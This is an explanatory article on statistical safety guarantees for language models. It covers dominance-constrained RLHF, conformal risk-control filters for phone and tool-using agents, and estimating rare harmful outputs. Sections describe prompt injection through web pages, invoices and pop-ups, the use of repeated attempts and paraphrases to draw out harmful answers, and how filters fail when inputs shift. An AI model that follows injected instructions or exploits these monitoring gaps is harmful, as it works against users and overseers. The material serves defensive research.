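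GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts, with Llama-3.2-3B as the starting model. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with ties in the rest. Some of this advantage may come from training under a stricter constraint. A developer who wants to be confident about the rate of harmful answers could run the same kind of held-out test on yes-or-no labels instead of costs.

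### Comparing whole distributions

A limit can also cover more of the distribution than its average. Suppose a reference model and two new models each give four answers, sorted by cost:

| Answer | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | −8 | −10 | −20 |
| Second | −2 | −6 | −15 |
| Third | 2 | −1 | −5 |
| Worst | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Average | −0.5 | −3.5 | −7 |

Model B has the lowest average harm, but its worst answer is more harmful than the reference model's. When each model's answers are ranked by harm, Model A's answer is less harmful than the reference model's at every rank. This is a case of first-order stochastic dominance, in which one distribution is at least as low as the other at every quantile. So the share of Model A's answers above any harm threshold is no larger than the reference model's.

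*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), a training method based on this idea. Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD measures the improvement at each quantile, counts any worsening as zero, and requires the average improvement to reach a minimum κ. To make this trainable, RAD smooths the calculation and gives each answer a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed.

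When worsening counts as zero, large improvements can again compensate for it. Model A improves by 2, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3. Model B improves by 12, 13 and 7 and gets worse by 6, which RAD counts as an average improvement of 8. With κ at 5, Model B passes and Model A fails. In this form the constraint is even looser than a limit on the average, which would count Model B's worst answer against it. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, but say that such worsening typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

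RAD can also give more weight to the worst quantiles. It can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst answers, such as the worst 10%. In the example, putting all the weight on the worst quarter gives Model A an improvement of 3 and Model B none. It can also use value at risk (VaR), which is a single quantile. Requiring the 95th percentile of cost to be at most zero allows at most 5% unsafe answers, so VaR corresponds to a chance constraint.

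Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and compared the results with Safe RLHF. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe, up from 55% before safety training. Five of the seven RAD versions had a higher share of safe answers, with CVaR highest at 97%. The unweighted version reached 92% and VaR 88%, so the paper's claim that RAD consistently produces more safe answers does not hold for every version.

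The CVaR model gave safe answers more often than Safe RLHF even though its average cost was higher, which is direct evidence that a lower average cost does not always mean fewer unsafe answers. However, the reward model usually rated the CVaR model's answers as less helpful than Safe RLHF's.

The researchers also tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts that they had not used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers with Safe RLHF's:

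| RAD version | Less harmful | Tie | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power weighting | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
| Exponential weighting | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Unweighted | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |

The power and exponential versions, which give more weight to the more harmful answers, had the clearest advantage. For CVaR, the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. This kind of comparison doesn't measure how often answers are harmful, since the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful.

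Dominance also limits harm only relative to the reference model. Here 45% of that model's answers were unsafe, so a new model could dominate it fully and still give unsafe answers 45% of the time.

### Severity and new prompts

Which model counts as safest depends on the quantity that a developer limits. Suppose three models each give 1,000 answers:

| Costs of the answers | Average cost | Unsafe share | Average of C⁺ | Average of worst 5% | Highest cost |
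|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at −10, 500 at 5 | −2.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 990 at −10, 10 at 50 | −9.4 | 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| 900 at −10, 100 at 0.5 | −8.95 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model with ten answers at 50 has the best average and the lowest unsafe share. Under a chance constraint that allows 5% unsafe answers, it passes and the model with 100 answers at 0.5 fails, although its worst answers have harm scores 100 times as high. The unsafe share would still be 1% if those ten answers scored 5,000 each. CVaR depends on severity, but it averages over the tail, so the 40 safe answers among the worst 50 lower it to 2.

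A developer can combine limits, for example by allowing at most 5% of answers to have a cost above zero and at most 0.01% to have a cost above 20. Checking the stricter limit takes about 30,000 completions even if none of them exceeds 20. This limit also assumes that a higher cost means greater harm, which is only partly true. Safe RLHF's cost model learns from harm rankings, but also from labels that only mark answers as safe or unsafe. An easily recognised crude insult could therefore get a higher cost than subtly dangerous medical advice.

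All these methods also depend on the prompts that a developer uses for training and testing. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts after release, and warn that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. Suppose a model's answers have a harm score of −10, except on one kind of prompt, where they score 5. If that kind makes up 1% of the test prompts, the average is −9.85. If it grew to 60% of real traffic, the average would be −1, still within the limit, but the share of unsafe answers would be 60 times as large.

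A kind of prompt that is missing from the training data has no effect on the average, the violation rate or the quantiles that training controls. Training may miss harmful answers even when the data contains the same question in different words. One paraphrase of Angell and colleagues' question about xenophobic attitudes was far more likely to get a harmful answer than the original. Training on the original wording alone would almost never have produced a harmful answer to penalise.

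## Can a filter guarantee that the harmful rate stays below a limit?

A filter can keep the average rate at which it releases harmful content below a chosen limit, even if the model it filters is unsafe and the filter's scores are poor. The guarantee depends on correctly labelled examples that resemble the cases the filter will later screen. It doesn't restrict how much harmless material the filter withholds, so a filter with poor scores may meet its limit by releasing very little.

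### Choosing the threshold

Conformal risk control, a statistical method from Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, chooses a filter's threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used to train the filter. Suppose a developer has 999 completions that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and wants at most 1% of future completions to be harmful and still get past the filter.

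1. The detector gives each of the 999 completions a risk score between 0 and 1.
2. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the harmful completions that score at or below it, because the filter would release them.
3. The developer adds one to this count and divides by 1,000.
4. The developer picks the highest threshold at which the result is at most 1%.

With *n* calibration cases and a limit of α, the condition is

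(number of harmful cases released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, at most nine harmful cases may pass. The counts might look like this:

| Threshold | Completions released | Harmful ones among them | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 700 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 850 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 930 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 980 | 14 | 1.5% |

Of these four thresholds, the developer would choose 0.6.

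The extra one in the formula stands for the next completion, which nobody has labelled yet. If the developer knew its label, they could choose the highest threshold at which at most ten of all 1,000 completions were harmful and released. If the new completion is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is harmful and released would then be at most 1%. The real rule counts the new completion as harmful and released, so its threshold is never higher than the one chosen with the label known. Since a lower threshold can't release more harmful completions, the chance is at most 1% under the real rule too.

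This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 1,000 completions is equally likely. A new completion from different users, or from people who have learned to fool the filter, is not exchangeable with the old ones.

The guarantee holds even if the detector's scores are poor, but the filter then releases fewer completions. If 5% of completions are harmful and the detector assigns scores at random, the filter can release only about a fifth of all completions. The rule picks the most permissive threshold that qualifies, so it lets through harmful completions up to the limit where it can. If only eight of the 999 completions are harmful, it releases everything.

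A strict limit requires a large calibration set. Even if no harmful case passes the filter, the corrected rate with n labelled completions is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 labelled completions.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. If the scores have no ties and harmful cases are plentiful, about 46% of filters calibrated on 999 completions have a true rate above 1%, and about 7% have one above 1.5%. The lower rates of the other filters bring the average to 1%. A developer who wants 95% confidence in one particular filter can instead require that the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its rate be at most 1%. At most four harmful completions out of 999 may then pass, instead of nine.

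### A share of proposed or of executed actions?

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to protect people from AI agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Such an agent could send money to the wrong person or share private photographs. Before each action, a model called the Guardian uses the user's goal, the screen and the proposed action to give the action a risk score. If the score is at or below the calibrated threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or make the agent reconsider.

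CORA's formula limits how many actions are both harmful and executed, as a share of all the actions that the agent proposes. The paper describes a 1% limit differently, as ensuring that on average "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". Autonomous actions are the ones the phone executes without asking, so this is a share of a smaller total. The two rates are related as follows:

harmful share of executed actions = (harmful and executed share of all proposals) / (executed share of all proposals)

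Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the phone executes 200, ten of which are harmful. The harmful executed actions are 1% of all proposals, which satisfies the formula, but 5% of executed actions. The 1% is a joint rate, the share of proposals that are both harmful and executed, while the 5% is a conditional rate, the share of executed actions that are harmful.

A filter can meet a joint limit by blocking at random. If 5% of proposals are harmful and the filter randomly blocks four-fifths of all proposals, harmful executed actions fall to 1% of proposals. The conditional rate, which is the share of executed actions that are harmful, is still 5%. To lower it, a filter has to be better than chance at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

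The difference between the joint and conditional rates is negligible when the filter blocks few proposals. If it blocks 2% of them, a joint rate of 1% corresponds to a conditional rate of 1.02%. The difference becomes serious when the detector is poor or harm is common, because the filter then has to block a large share of proposals.

### How CORA performed

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% limit on the harmful rate. Calibration set the threshold at 0.952, at which the phone executed about 90% of proposed actions. Harmful executed actions made up 2.42% of all proposed actions and 2.7% of executed actions, both below the limit.

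The researchers compared this with fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and cite the larger number of executed actions as an advantage of calibration. However, the gain was small. At a threshold of 0.5, the phone executed about 86% of actions, with a harm rate of 0.56%. Calibration therefore allowed four percentage points more actions but more than four times as much harm, which is an improvement only if 5% harm is acceptable. A fixed threshold of 0.952 would have given the same result, but calibration provides a way to find that number.

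Calibration also compensates for a weaker detector. CORA normally gives the Guardian the user's original goal separately from the text on the screen, so that a malicious pop-up can't pass as an instruction. Without this separation, the harm rate at a threshold of 0.7 was 5.58% instead of 1.30%. Calibration lowered the threshold to 0.378, which brought the rate down to 4.19%, within the limit.

In another test, CORA exceeded its limit. The threshold was again 0.952, but this time 5.67% of actions were harmful and executed. The phone also executed more actions overall, 93% instead of 90%, so the Diagnostician had probably released some actions that the threshold had stopped. The guarantee covers only the threshold's decision. If a second model or a hurried user can approve an action afterwards, the developer has to calibrate the whole procedure. (The paper's short proof of the guarantee has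 a gap as well, because it treats the new case as interchangeable with the cases that determined the threshold. The argument with the imaginary threshold closes it.)

Feng and colleagues also built a benchmark, Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful tasks in 29 apps. In a third of them the user asks for something harmful, in another third on-screen text is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent makes a dangerous mistake of its own. Under CORA, harmful executed actions made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed ones, so CORA would meet a 5% limit only if the rate is measured over all steps. The guarantee doesn't apply here, because the researchers wrote these tasks independently of the calibration data.

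When they added 150 harmless tasks, the first rate dropped to 2.19%, only because the total number of steps had doubled.

The comparison with unprotected agents and other safeguards is hard to use. The paper defines the goal achievement rate as the share of steps that the phone executes. This should be 100% for an unprotected agent, but the reported values for such agents on the harmful tasks range from 38% to 55%. Three of the rival systems also have a lower harm rate among executed steps than among all steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

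How often CORA interrupts harmless activity depends heavily on the test. On the 150 harmless tasks, it called in the Diagnostician at 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, it caught 76% of the risky cases but flagged 54% of the safe ones. A user interrupted that often would probably turn the safeguard off or start confirming everything without reading it.

### How much a filter must withhold

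A limit on the conditional rate forces a filter to withhold a minimum share of outputs, however good its detector is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates this minimum. Let μ be the harmful rate before filtering, α the limit on released outputs, and *p* the share of outputs that the filter releases. At most a share α of the released outputs is harmful, and at worst every withheld output is harmful, so

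μ ≤ α × p + (1 − p)

It follows that the withheld share, 1 − p, is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If 5% of a model's outputs are harmful and the limit is 1% of released outputs, even a perfect filter must withhold at least 0.04/0.99, or about 4%, of all outputs. For example, if 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a perfect filter that withholds 405 of them leaves 95 harmful outputs among 9,595, just under 1%. Only a safer model or a looser limit can reduce this minimum, so a larger calibration set or a better statistical method would not help.

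The formula assumes that the loss from one output can reach 1, as it does when harm is a yes-or-no label. If the loss cannot exceed a smaller number *M*, the minimum rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because each withheld output removes less loss.

When a model is rarely harmful, the minimum share of completions a filter must withhold is tiny, and the detector matters far more. Suppose the harmful rate is 0.1% and the limit is 0.01%, so the minimum is 0.09%. The detector from the false-flag example, which catches 90% of harmful completions and flags 1% of harmless ones, withholds 1.089%, about 12 times as much, and still narrowly misses the limit. Out of a million completions, it releases 989,110, of which 100 are harmful, a rate of 0.0101%. The same filter would meet a joint limit, because those 100 are exactly 0.01% of the full million.

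Kotte tested filters on tasks with much higher error rates, where the minimum share of outputs a filter must withhold is a real obstacle. Six open models extracted names from text, answered factual questions, took multiple-choice tests and filled in structured records. On the hardest set, questions people typed into Google, about 80% of answers were wrong on average. A filter would have to withhold at least 78% of all answers to reduce the error rate among the released ones to 10%.

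Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error-rate limit, with limits between 5% and 20%. For only 80 of them, the best of three statistical methods found a threshold that it could certify, with 90% confidence, to keep the error rate within the limit. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 80 on test data from the same source as the calibration data.

### When the inputs change

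Kotte then calibrated filters on one dataset and used them on another. Some moved from names in newswire articles to names in social media posts or Wikipedia, and others from trivia questions to Google queries. The filters exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. For example, when one 14-billion-parameter model's filter moved to Google queries, 44% of the answers it released were wrong. In the two transfers that stayed within the limit, the filter released almost nothing.

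Kotte tested these transfers on name extraction and question answering, not on harmful content. Before filtering, the error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, far above typical rates of harmful answers, so the size of the failures can't be applied to harmful content. The cause is still relevant, because a threshold that suits one kind of input may not suit another. Smaller changes can matter too. In an earlier run, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of a dataset in its original order and tested on the rest, and the filter exceeded its limit in 15 of 25 cases.

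Kotte also tried thresholds that adjust after each released answer, and these failed in 14 of the 16 transfers as well. But this may reflect a mistake in the method. Kotte's filter releases an output if its confidence score is above the threshold, and the update rule in the paper lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the filter more permissive when it should become stricter. Consistent with this, in eight of the 14 failures the adjusting filter withheld 10% of outputs or less, although it needed to withhold at least a third. So these runs do not show that adaptive thresholds can't work.

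A different monitor, which received the correct answer for every output, including the withheld ones, never exceeded the limit in the 16 transfers. On easier data, it released between 65% and 97% of outputs. Kotte proves that a guarantee under arbitrary change requires such complete feedback. A filter that receives feedback only on the outputs it released cannot detect whether similar outputs have since become dangerous. For harmful content, people would have to keep labelling withheld outputs as well as released ones.

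Developers can correct for some changes without new labels. Feng and colleagues give more weight to calibration cases from apps that have become more common. If payment apps supply 5% of the calibration actions but 20% of actual use, each payment action counts four times as much. This adjusts for a new mix of apps, but not for a new kind of fraud within one of them. Feng and colleagues don't claim that it always restores the full guarantee.

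How far the rate can rise depends on how much the inputs have changed. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard bound, under which the rate is at most the original limit plus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If 5% of future cases are of a completely new kind and the rest are as before, a 1% limit rises to 6%. The bound helps only if the developer knows roughly how large the change is, which isn't the case when a new attack takes them by surprise.

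### A separate limit for each field

The harmful rate can stay below an overall limit but still be high in one part of the traffic, even if the inputs don't change. Rahman and colleagues study this in AI agents that use tools by filling in fields, such as the recipient, body and optional attachment of an email. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an invoice that the agent reads. It may be fine for an invoice to influence the amount of a payment, but its hidden text should never change the account that receives the money.

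The researchers sort fields into roles, such as target (who or what the action is directed at), credential, command and content. A violation occurs if untrusted text changes a field against the user's intention and the filter lets the change pass. The earlier bound for rare prompts also applies to rare roles and small groups of users. The rate within such a role or group can be as high as the overall limit divided by its share of the total.

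In the researchers' data, about 12% of fields are targets. An overall limit of 1% therefore allows a violation rate of about 8% among targets if all the violations occur in them. To guarantee 1% for targets through an overall limit, the developer would have to lower that limit to 0.12%, and the filter would then block many harmless fields of other kinds.

Rahman and colleagues solve this by running conformal risk control separately for each role, with its own calibration cases, threshold and limit. When a field is flagged, the system can restore a value that came from the user instead of stopping the whole action. If there is no such value, it can leave the decision to a person.

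The tests used recorded runs of six models under attack in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On InjecAgent, a filter with an overall limit of 10% kept the overall violation rate at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. On AgentDojo, several filters each used a single threshold calibrated to a 1% limit for targets, but weighted the fields differently. Their violation rate for targets ranged from 0% to 21.2%, depending on the method and the model. With separate thresholds, it was never above 0.3%.

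That protection also affects many harmless fields. In the following comparison, an attack succeeds if it changes at least one high-risk field, and the system either blocks flagged actions or restores trusted values. The last column shows the share of harmless fields affected.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, blocking | Tasks completed, restoring | Harmless fields affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
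| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Conformal, one overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on the defence PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal, one limit per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The overall limit was 10% and the limits for targets and credentials were 1% or 2%, so the stricter limits explain part of the difference between the two conformal methods. The fixed threshold let through a few attacks, but with it the agent completed nearly three times as many tasks when the system blocked flagged actions. Which is preferable depends on the agent's task, such as sorting newsletters or paying bills. The researchers computed all these figures from recordings, so they don't count tasks that an agent could have completed by trying another route after a block.

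Separate thresholds also met a 2% limit for targets in all eight tests on other models and attacks, without recalibration. Fixed thresholds for each role did equally well, so this success came from the separation rather than the conformal formula. The formula did help when the researchers recalibrated on the new data, raising compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%.

In a harder test, the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word in the field, and the detector became nearly useless. After recalibration, separate limits kept the violation rate for targets at 0.04%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

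Dividing the data by role also requires enough calibration cases for each role. Each model had between 145 and 531 target fields, enough for a 1% limit, but only between 0 and 22 credential fields. Even with no violations, 22 cases cannot support a limit below 1/23, or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined credentials with targets and commands under one 1% limit. They acknowledge that this no longer guarantees 1% for credentials, which could make up a small share of the combined group but account for most of its violations.

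A limit for each role can still be too lenient if attacks are rare. The violation rate counts all fields in a role, so it equals the share of fields that are attacked multiplied by the share of those attacks that succeed. In the benchmarks, attacks covered 85% to 94% of target fields, so the violation rate was close to the attack success rate. If attackers target only 1% of fields in real use, a 1% limit is satisfied even when every attack succeeds. Calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this because the limit then applies to the share of attacks that succeed.

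### Limiting interference instead of harm

The filters described so far limit how much harmful material gets through, but not how much material they wrongly withhold. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse. Its filter works while the model is writing, and its guarantee limits how often the filter interferes with a completion that would have been safe anyway.

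At each step, the model proposes a token. A classifier then estimates the value of the text so far, which is the probability that the completion will be safe if the model continues as usual. If the value is at least a threshold *c*, the software keeps the token. Otherwise it draws another. If all the candidates in a batch fail, it keeps the one with the highest value.

With exact values, a low threshold rarely disturbs a safe completion. Suppose the model would give 1,000 answers to a prompt, of which 950 are safe, and *c* is 0.5. Among answers whose value falls below 0.5 at some point, more end up unsafe than safe. Since only 50 answers are unsafe, the filter can disturb fewer than 50 safe ones, or about 5% of the 950. In general, if a share *p* of the answers to a prompt would be safe without the filter, the disturbed share of the safe ones is at most

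(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

For several prompts, the bound is the average of this expression over the safe completions. When *p* is 95%, raising *c* to 0.8 increases the bound from about 5% to 21%, and raising *c* to 0.9 increases it to 47%.

If the values were exact and an acceptable token were always available, the chance of an unsafe answer would also be limited, to at most 1 − *c* for any prompt. But a trained classifier only estimates the values, so neither this limit nor the one on interference automatically holds. Einbinder and colleagues use conformal risk control to restore the limit on interference. They count how many completions in a calibration set of safe ones each threshold would disturb, and choose *c* accordingly. There is no such calibration for the harmful rate, so a developer can specify that the filter should disturb at most 5% of safe completions, but then has to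 measure how many harmful ones remain.

In one experiment, the researchers allowed a great deal of interference:

| Dataset | Harmful without the filter | Harmful with the filter | Safe completions it may disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 6.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 6.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 7.5% | 65% |

The filter removed between about half and three-quarters of the harmful completions. A completion counts as disturbed if at least one token differs from what the model would have written. The user still gets an answer, so the permitted interference is less severe than it looks. Across a range of settings, the filtered answers stayed closer to the originals than answers from three rival methods did, and they were about as helpful or more so.

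The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final answers. The filter may therefore have learned that model's particular criteria for safety, and the improvement might be smaller with a different judge.

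## How likely is a harmful answer to one particular prompt?

A limit on the average rate leaves open what happens when people ask the same question many times. Let *p* be the per-prompt probability, the chance that one answer to the question is harmful. Each answer is then safe with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, all *n* of them are safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

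1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On the patchy system described earlier, an affected prompt has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer. Someone who asks it 20 times has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting at least one harmful answer. On the even system, where *p* is 0.01%, the chance over 20 tries is about 0.2%.

| Chance per answer | 20 tries | 1,000 tries | 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
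| 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.002% | 0.1% | 63% |

The expected number of harmful answers is n × p, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a million queries produce one on average, but they produce none 37% of the time and two or more 26% of the time. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the expected number and the chance of at least one as equal, which is a good approximation only when n × p is well below 1.

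The formula assumes that every try starts a new conversation under the same settings. If earlier answers stay in the conversation, they become part of the prompt, and *p* changes from one try to the next. The tries don't have to come from the same person, so a million people who each ask the same question once count as a million tries.

When the prompts differ, each has its own probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer becomes

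1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the aggregate risk mentioned earlier, which Jones and colleagues forecast.

Repeating a prompt affects the two imaginary systems differently, even though they have the same harmful rate. If someone picks a prompt at random and asks it 20 times, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 0.2% on the even system and 0.09% on the patchy one. Most prompts on the patchy system are safe however often anyone repeats them, while the chance of a harmful answer to one of the few affected prompts soon approaches 100%.

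Small tests easily miss harmful answers that appear only after many attempts. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes an attack that fails thousands of times in an evaluation but works after perhaps a million attempts in real use. If *p*, the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, is one in 100,000, a test of 5,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of producing one, while a million attempts are almost certain to.

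### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues measured how much repeating a request matters for five small open models. They used the 313 plainly harmful requests mentioned earlier, which come from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Each model answered every request once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
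|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B's 0.3% is one request out of 313. The higher temperature could explain part of the increase, but the number of requests with a harmful answer also kept growing as the researchers drew more samples at temperature 1.

The last column counts a request whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or 5,000 were, so Llama-3.1-8B's 74% is not the chance of a harmful answer for someone who asks once. A request with a *p* of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, so the column roughly shows how many requests have a *p* of at least that size. The remaining 26% may not be safe, because their probabilities could be too small to show up in 10,000 answers.

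More samples also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B initially gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. This can happen whenever one model has a few large risks and another has many small ones. For example, one model might answer 2% of requests harmfully half of the time and the others never, while a second has a *p* of 0.1% on every request. After one try per request, the first model has given harmful answers to 1% of requests on average and the second to 0.1%. After 1,000 tries, the figures are 2% and 63%. The second model is therefore safer for people who ask once, but less safe than the first against someone willing to ask more than about 20 times.

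All these results depend on one automated judge, a small language model fine-tuned to rate how much an answer helps with a harmful request. It gives scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, even a judge that wrongly flagged only one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests on a model that never gave a harmful one.

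Olmo-3-7B's low result suggests that the judge is better than that. If false alarms were equally common for every request, they could affect at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, because a higher rate would have pushed its total above 17.9%. At that rate, false alarms could explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. But the judge may make more mistakes on another model's answers, for instance if that model often discusses a harmful topic without giving real help. The judge may also miss harmful answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

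### Sampling from a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still reveals little about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. In the notation used earlier, where *h(x, c)* is 1 if completion *x* is a harmful answer to prompt *c*, and with *q* for the altered model's probabilities,

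r(c) = the average, over completions x drawn from q, of (p(x | c) / q(x | c)) × h(x, c)

The fraction is a weight. If the altered model gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts only a thousandth. Here is an example with just three possible answers:

| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Contribution per appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 0 |
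| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 30% | 0.000267 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

The true probability of a harmful answer is 0.01%. In 95% of cases, a sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain nothing harmful, so the estimate would be zero. A typical sample of 500 from the altered model contains A 150 times and B 100 times, so the estimate is (150 × 0.000267 + 100 × 0.0001) / 500 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Estimates from the altered model would usually be within about 10% of the true probability.

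Real models can word a harmful answer in very many ways, and the importance weights vary far more, so importance sampling saves fewer samples. On the benchmark, it matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The researchers also used harmless questions to test for two unwanted behaviours, which were flattering agreement with the user and making up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattering agreement, which was rarer.

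The altered model must differ enough from the original to make harmful answers more common, but not so much that it mostly gives harmful answers the original would almost never give. The estimate would then depend on a few answers with large weights. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to find a good setting, then used that setting for all of them. They also blended in the original model's probabilities so that the altered model could produce every harmful answer the original can, which the method requires.

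Even so, a limited sample may miss some kinds of harm. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* estimates rare behaviour of the open model Qwen 3 4B by mixing a second model into it and extrapolating from the mixtures. A comment on the post gives an example in which mixing makes the insult "numbskull" more common but leaves "buffoon" as rare as before, so the estimated probability of insults is wrong. Importance sampling uses a different calculation, and its estimates are correct on average over many repetitions. But if the altered model rarely says "buffoon", most samples will not contain the word, and most estimates will be too low.

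The smallest published probabilities are the least certain. The comparison with plain sampling left out requests that had produced nothing harmful in 10,000 ordinary answers, so it could check only probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more. It cannot confirm the estimate of one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the question about xenophobic attitudes, or the estimate of five in a trillion for Phi-4's answer to another question. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to a model they reach only through a website.

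*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) is a parallel attempt to estimate rare outputs of a fixed prompt. According to Angell and colleagues, it uses a different sampling technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, and its experiments measure the readability of texts from a model trained on simple stories, while their own experiments concern safety failures.

### The same question in other words

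A per-prompt probability applies to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without asking for wordings that would get around safeguards. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four requests, which left 309. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was zero with the original wording and 14% with the worst paraphrase.

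Some exaggeration is likely here, because the highest of 25 imprecise estimates will often be one that is too high. The researchers checked this by drawing 100 ordinary answers for each of 100 requests, once with the original wording and once with the paraphrase that had the highest estimate. The table shows how many requests received at least one harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Paraphrase with the highest estimate |
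|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

So the effect is real, although rewording a prompt can also change its meaning. A few of the published paraphrases are milder than the originals, and a model may reasonably answer a milder question more often.

Rewording a prompt can raise the chance of a harmful answer much more than repeating it. By the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, someone who asked the original question about xenophobic attitudes a million times would have about a 12% chance of getting a harmful answer, while someone who asked the worst paraphrase three times would have a 63% chance. A developer who promises a low probability for each prompt therefore has to consider the other ways people might ask the same thing.

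### A proven lower bound

Importance sampling produces an estimate, which may be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a lower bound, a number that the true probability cannot fall below. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful answers would give *p* exactly, but the tree is far too large to search completely.

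A partial search is enough to give a lower bound on *p*. Suppose it has found two separate harmful beginnings. The model reaches one with probability 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01%, and the other with probability 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005%. Then *p* is at least 0.015%, because the unexplored branches can only add to the total. This would prove the model exceeds a limit of 0.01% for that prompt.

The search concentrates on beginnings that are fairly probable and for which the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful answers. This resemblance is only a rough guide, and where it is a poor one, the bound will be lower than it could have been but still correct. Further searching can only raise the bound. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson limits discussed earlier, the bound has no confidence level.

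To prove in the same way that *p* is at most 0.01%, a developer would have to find harmless answers that together make up at least 99.99% of the probability. This is hardly feasible for answers of more than a few words. Nazeri and colleagues take their upper limits from ordinary sampling. A low lower bound is no evidence that a model meets a limit, because the search may have missed the branches where most of the harm is.

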